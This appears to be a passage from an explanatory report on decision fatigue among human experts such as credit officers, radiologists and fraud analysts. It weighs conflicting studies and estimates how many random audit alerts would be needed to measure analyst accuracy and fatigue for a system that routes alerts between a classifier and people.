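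Baer and Schnall estimate that the bank would have earned another $509,023 that month if its approval rate had stayed at the morning level all day. This figure is much less certain than the pattern. They assume that approval itself made companies more likely to repay, but officers may have approved companies that were better risks in ways the data did not record. The figure also comes from only about 32 additional repaid loans. These averaged nearly $16,000 each, while the median loan was $3,570, so a few large loans could account for most of the total. The study had no record of breaks, so it can't show that rest caused the recovery.

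Other results conflict. According to the review *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, a study of 386,924 forecasts found that financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested for decision fatigue among staff at a national medical advice line and found no evidence of it. They point out that most earlier evidence came from analyzing existing records without a test plan fixed in advance.

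Brown, Burck and Neep (2024), in *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, also found no significant link between workload and accuracy in 1,152 X-ray assessments at an Australian hospital. Their study is weak evidence against a fatigue effect because it measured the workload of the whole department, which had one radiographer on the quietest shift and three on the busiest. The number of X-rays per person may therefore have changed little.

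In three settings where studies found a change, people moved towards the more common answer. Mammogram readers and baggage screeners flagged fewer cases as time went on, and credit officers approved fewer requests. Whether this shift is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, readers detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women after 100 cases but also raised 10 fewer false alarms, or 50 fewer false alarms for each cancer they no longer detected. In a fraud team, the same exchange would be an improvement if a missed fraud were as bad as 17.5 false alarms, and a loss if it were as bad as 88. A bank therefore needs separate fatigue curves for missed frauds and false alarms.

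The measured declines are also much smaller than the simulated ones. On CIFAR-100, the simulated experts peaked at 80% to 100% accuracy and could fall as low as 40% to 50%. Even the fast-working baggage screeners lost only seven points. The tests with an expert who hardly tired are probably the better guide. In those tests, the fatigue-aware system led by 0.8 points when all systems were trained for that expert.

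### When the best analyst's record looks worst

Good assignment can make an analyst look less accurate without any tiredness. Suppose 20 easy and 20 hard alerts arrive each day, and two analysts can take 20 each:

| Analyst | Accuracy on easy alerts | Accuracy on hard alerts | Accuracy on a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| B | 92% | 60% | 76% |

The best plan gives A all the hard alerts and B all the easy ones, which yields 34.4 correct decisions a day instead of 32.7 with random assignment. A's recorded accuracy is then 80% and B's is 92%, although A is better at both kinds. Alves and colleagues want to correct this unfairness by periodically giving every analyst some random alerts. The plan also leaves the expertise model without new data on how A does on easy alerts or B on hard ones, so if either analyst changes, there may be no recent cases with which to update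 the model.

In this example, using two of each analyst's 20 slots for random alerts lowers the expected total only slightly, from 34.40 to 34.23, because someone had to review those alerts anyway. The loss is larger if the random alerts include ones that the classifier would otherwise decide. In the earlier example of an analyst with 20 slots for 80 alerts, using two slots for random alerts lowers the gain over the classifier from 7.0 correct decisions to about 6.8.

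The larger difficulty is that measuring accuracy takes a long time. Estimating A's accuracy to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 170 random alerts. At two a day, which uses a tenth of A's slots, that takes about four months. A team of 50 would need about 8,500 random reviews. The miss rate is even harder to estimate, because only fraudulent alerts count toward it. In Alves and colleagues' main simulated scenario, about 11% of alerts were fraudulent, so 170 random alerts would include only about 19 frauds. At that scenario's miss rate of about 17%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

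Checking past decisions doesn't change who gets which case, but each check takes up a review slot without deciding a new case. At the hospital that Ivanovic and colleagues studied, each radiologist on a clinical shift also reviews three randomly selected scans, which adds 12% to 16% to a shift of 19 to 26 scans.

Airports learn more from fewer checks by adding cases with known answers. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the projected threats both measure screeners' performance and give them feedback that they would rarely get from real threats. In the four-month experiment, these images made up only about 2% of what the screeners with long sessions inspected. A bank could similarly add invented fraudulent applications, which would give it more cases for measuring how often its experts catch fraud. These applications would have to look real,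 and they could not be used to measure false alarms.

Random cases can also help separate fatigue from difficulty, as long as they arrive at random times of day. If a bank sends hard alerts in the morning while its analysts are fresh, their recorded accuracy on ordinary alerts could rise through the day even as they tire. Nine analysts who each review two random alerts a day would review 360 in a month of 20 working days. Comparing the first and second halves of the shift would then reveal a fall in accuracy only if it were about seven percentage points or more. After a year, the same comparison could detect a fall of about two points.
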